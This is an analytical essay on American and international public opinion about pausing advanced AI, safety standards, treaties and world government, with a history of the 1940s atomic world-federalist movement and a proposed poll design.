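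There is little sign that three years of warnings have increased support for a pause. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51% of Americans in favour and 25% against. The question was worded differently then, so support may have risen or fallen somewhat since.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. The options included a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe.

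- Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- They preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21%.
- They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The share of voters who chose a ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative they were offered, so a campaigner and an AI company could each cite an accurate figure to Congress. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, because support for banning a local data centre also depended on the alternative. 57% wanted a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no rules for its AI, compared with 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

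This is the best evidence that most people prefer milder measures, but the question made the mild option unusually attractive by describing standards that would include guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they think nobody knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence. Voters who chose standards may have accepted the pollster's assumption that the standards would work, and may not reject a halt if they would not.

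Another answer from the same survey supports this reading. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control of it, 82% agreed. Taken literally, they favored halting superintelligence, since nobody can demonstrate such control today. The comparison with the ban is imperfect, because the ban would also have stopped weaker systems and because people tend to agree with statements that sound like common sense. Still, a halt is apparently much more popular as a condition companies must meet than as a prohibition.

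Most opposition to superintelligence is conditional. In its 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette first described "superhuman AI" and the controversy over it to respondents. Thirty percent then said nobody should ever develop it, and about another 34% would allow it only after somebody confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Just 16% were content for companies to go ahead under roughly present conditions.

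*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in late September 2026 opposed companies building superintelligent AI. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an older poll in which 16% disagreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence and 21% didn't know. The questions are too different to establish a trend, but the results give no sign that the alarms of 2026 caused a surge in opposition.

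### The fear of losing to China

Competition with China ranks fairly low among Americans' aims for AI when pollsters ask about each aim separately, although the usual objection to slowing down is that China would not. Ortutay and Sanders report that in AP-NORC's September poll, slightly under half said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. In a June Pew Research Center survey, 43% similarly said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

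But someone can rate both aims as very important, so these figures do not show what people would give up. When pollsters make people choose, they usually choose safety, though some polls make that choice too easy. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But hardly anyone opposes being careful, and a company can be careful without being slow.

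In April 2026, a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research preferred stricter AI rules even if those rules might let China take the lead, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them. In a Change Research survey from the year before, a majority had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Voters evidently want both safety and a lead over China, and most choose safety when they can't have both.

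The result was closer in the Politico poll, where 43% thought it acceptable to slow down even if the United States fell behind other countries, and 37% did not. The same people had favoured a pause by 48% to 31%, so the lead shrank from 17 points to six. The two questions also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that about a tenth of those who support a slowdown stop supporting it for fear of falling behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that Trump's voters were especially likely to put America's lead first.

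Some people change their answers within a single survey once China comes up. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project associated with the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, found this in a poll from 2024 or earlier. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%.

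These questions are also worded as if the United States leads in AI. The Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans think China is ahead in AI as think the United States is, and many aren't sure. A question about giving up the US lead will make little sense to someone who believes China is already ahead.

Distrust of China matters more for a treaty than for American rules. In the same poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, as did 66% of Democrats. They may think a treaty would be useless, or they may only want inspectors to check compliance. Nobody seems to have asked them whether inspections would change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other in 1987, when they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's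 inspectors watch.

### Treaties and international authorities

Very few polls cover an enforced international halt to advanced AI or an international authority over it. The closest is a 2025 Program for Public Consultation survey on lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. In it, 74% of Americans wanted their government to work for a treaty banning these weapons and for an international agency to enforce the ban. Republicans and Democrats supported this almost equally. As with the domestic proposals, respondents had first read arguments against the idea, and at least 60% found each one convincing, including the argument that America's enemies could gain the upper hand. Support was higher in 2024, at 81%.

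This result strongly suggests that most Americans do not oppose international enforcement on principle. But a weapons ban would require little of them. Only governments buy such weapons, and people know of earlier treaties against chemical weapons and landmines. A halt to superintelligence, by contrast, would restrict some of the country's largest companies and could delay products that people want. The weapons proposal also did not cover foreign inspectors entering American bases, or what the agency could do to a government that cheated.

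Coordinating with allies on AI standards is a much milder kind of cooperation than a treaty with its own enforcement agency, but it was less popular. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 55% of voters supported it and 26% opposed it. Each of the survey's eight questions on domestic oversight drew more support, between 59% and 78%. The subject, the wording and the arguments people read beforehand seem to matter at least as much as how much power a proposal takes from national governments.

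Americans do not appear to object to a body just because it is international. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the three most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. But many people who chose a scientific organisation may have pictured an advisory panel rather than an authority that can close a laboratory.

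None of these polls describes anything like the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which limits computing power, or covers the use of force against a country that refuses to comply. Nobody knows how many Americans would support such a treaty, and support for pauses and safety standards is a poor guide.

### Discontent with politics at home

Many people already want large changes to their country's political system, which might make them more open to a different world order. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 17 advanced economies in spring 2021, 56% of people in the median country wanted major changes or complete reform. In the United States, 85% did, and about four in ten Americans wanted complete reform.

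The changes Americans want are mostly domestic. In a 2023 Pew survey, 87% favoured term limits for members of Congress, and 79% favoured a maximum age for elected officials in Washington. People who feel that their own politicians don't listen to them may be even less willing to hand power to international officials.

Pew also found in 2021 that many people who wanted major change had little or no confidence that it could happen. If voters think their own Congress cannot be reformed, they have little reason to expect nearly 200 governments to be reorganised. Their doubt could keep them from demanding a new world order even if they would welcome one.

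### World government in 17 countries

In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), political scientists Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, about their support for a world government. They randomly assigned people to different descriptions of it. Some descriptions left its form open, while others said that it would be democratic, that it would deal only with global issues such as climate change, or both. Because the assignment was random, differences in support between the groups show how much each feature mattered.

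People supported world government more when it was democratic and when its powers were limited to global problems. A world government with both features had majority support in most of the countries. The United States was the clearest exception, with more opposition than elsewhere.

The two features that raised support also address two common objections to global authority, that nobody could remove a tyrant at the top and that its powers would keep growing. People who respond to such safeguards are judging the proposal at least partly on its merits. If they were simply attached to the existing order, they would probably give much the same answer to every version.

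People in the survey could support a world government, though, without having to accept a new tax or imagine being outvoted on something they cared about. They could also picture a government that agreed with them, so a Russian and an Indian could both support a democratic world government while expecting it to do opposite things. The study was also not about AI. An AI authority would be narrower than even the limited version of a world government, which should make it more popular, but the power to close laboratories might make it less popular.

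The American result is a particular problem for campaigners because most of the companies that would have to stop are in the United States. An authority over AI could be popular almost everywhere else and still fail if Americans refused to join. The result also means that American polls, which supply most of the evidence on AI policy, may underestimate how much change people in other countries would accept.

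### The atomic scientists' campaign

In the 1940s, well-known scientists told Americans that the atomic bomb had made world government necessary. After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many physicists argued that other countries would soon have the bomb and that no defence could stop it. That November, Albert Einstein wrote in *The Atlantic* that the United States should entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, also thought permanent peace would need a world government. In 1946 a group of scientists made the case to the public in the bestseller *One World or None*.

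In August 1946, Gallup asked Americans whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including the United States. Fifty-four percent said yes and 24% said no. A year later, 56% said yes and 30% said no. No poll on AI has proposed a change this drastic.

Politicians took up parts of the idea. In June 1946, the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected it and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. In 1949, more than 100 members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make a world federation a basic aim of American foreign policy. The main campaign group, the United World Federalists,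 had about 47,000 members that year.

The movement then collapsed within a few years. By the early 1950s, fewer than half of Americans supported a world government in polls with similar wording. The United World Federalists lost many of their members, and several state legislatures withdrew resolutions supporting world federation.

The most common explanation is the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began the following June. Many Americans thought a world government that included Stalin was impossible, and one without him would not have prevented a nuclear war. Opponents also accused world federalists of disloyalty, which was an effective charge when suspected communist sympathies could end a career. The movement was also divided between members who wanted a world government limited to preventing war and those who wanted one that could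 also reduce poverty.

Support for world government may have been shallow from the start. In summer 1946, Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart studied American opinion on the atomic bomb for Cornell University and the Social Science Research Council. Nearly everyone knew about the bomb, and most people expected other countries to build their own, but only a small minority were very worried about it. Some people left the matter to the authorities, and others thought there was nothing they could do. People who felt this way could support a world government in a Gallup poll without doing anything to bring one about.

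Nearly everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, so a lack of information cannot explain the collapse. Attachment to the existing order also does not explain why a majority was willing to give up national control of the armed forces in 1946. The world had just been through its second great war in 30 years, and perhaps many people no longer thought the old order was safe. Their later loss of interest could also have been reasonable, since the plan depended on the Soviet government, which had refused to take part.

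In 1946, a frightened public was briefly willing to accept more change than almost any politician would offer, which is some encouragement for AI campaigners. But the atomic bomb had already killed well over 100,000 people by then, and AI has caused nothing comparable. Even after everyone had seen the bomb's effects, majority support in the polls was not enough to bring about the change.

### How to test what people would accept

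Nobody has shown that most people would reject far-reaching change to address AI risk. Americans prefer safety standards to a ban when the standards sound effective, and they seem less supportive of world government than people elsewhere, but neither finding shows what they think of a specific treaty. Nobody has shown public support for an enforced halt either, although campaigners sometimes quote polls on a pause as if they were evidence of it.

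To find out, a pollster would have to describe an actual proposal. A fair question might be:

*Some people want the United States, China and other countries to ban AI systems more powerful than today's, with international inspectors checking data centres. Others want each country to set its own strict safety rules. Which would you prefer, or have you not thought about it enough to say?*

The question includes strict national rules as an option because the AI Policy Institute's results show how much support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. The last option lets people say they have no opinion.

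The pollster could then add or omit four details at random:

- China has already agreed to join.
- Inspectors could enter American data centres without the government's permission.
- Members could use military force against a country that cheated.
- The ban would delay some new medicines.

Including or omitting each of the four details makes 16 versions. With 3,200 respondents, only 200 would read each version, but each detail would appear in half of them. The pollster could therefore compare the 1,600 people who read that China had joined with the 1,600 who did not, which is enough to detect a five-point difference. Testing each detail in a separate survey with the same precision would take four times as many people.

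If fewer than a third of people preferred the ban in every version, and most of the rest chose national rules, the claim that the public rejects this kind of change would be well supported. If the ban won a majority only when China had joined, people would be objecting to a one-sided sacrifice, not to international authority as such. If support collapsed when inspectors or force were mentioned, they would be objecting to enforcement, and a campaign that persuaded them to back a "treaty" without mentioning either would have achieved very little. If half of the respondents said they had not thought about it enough, that would be the most accurate estimate yet of public opinion on the subject.
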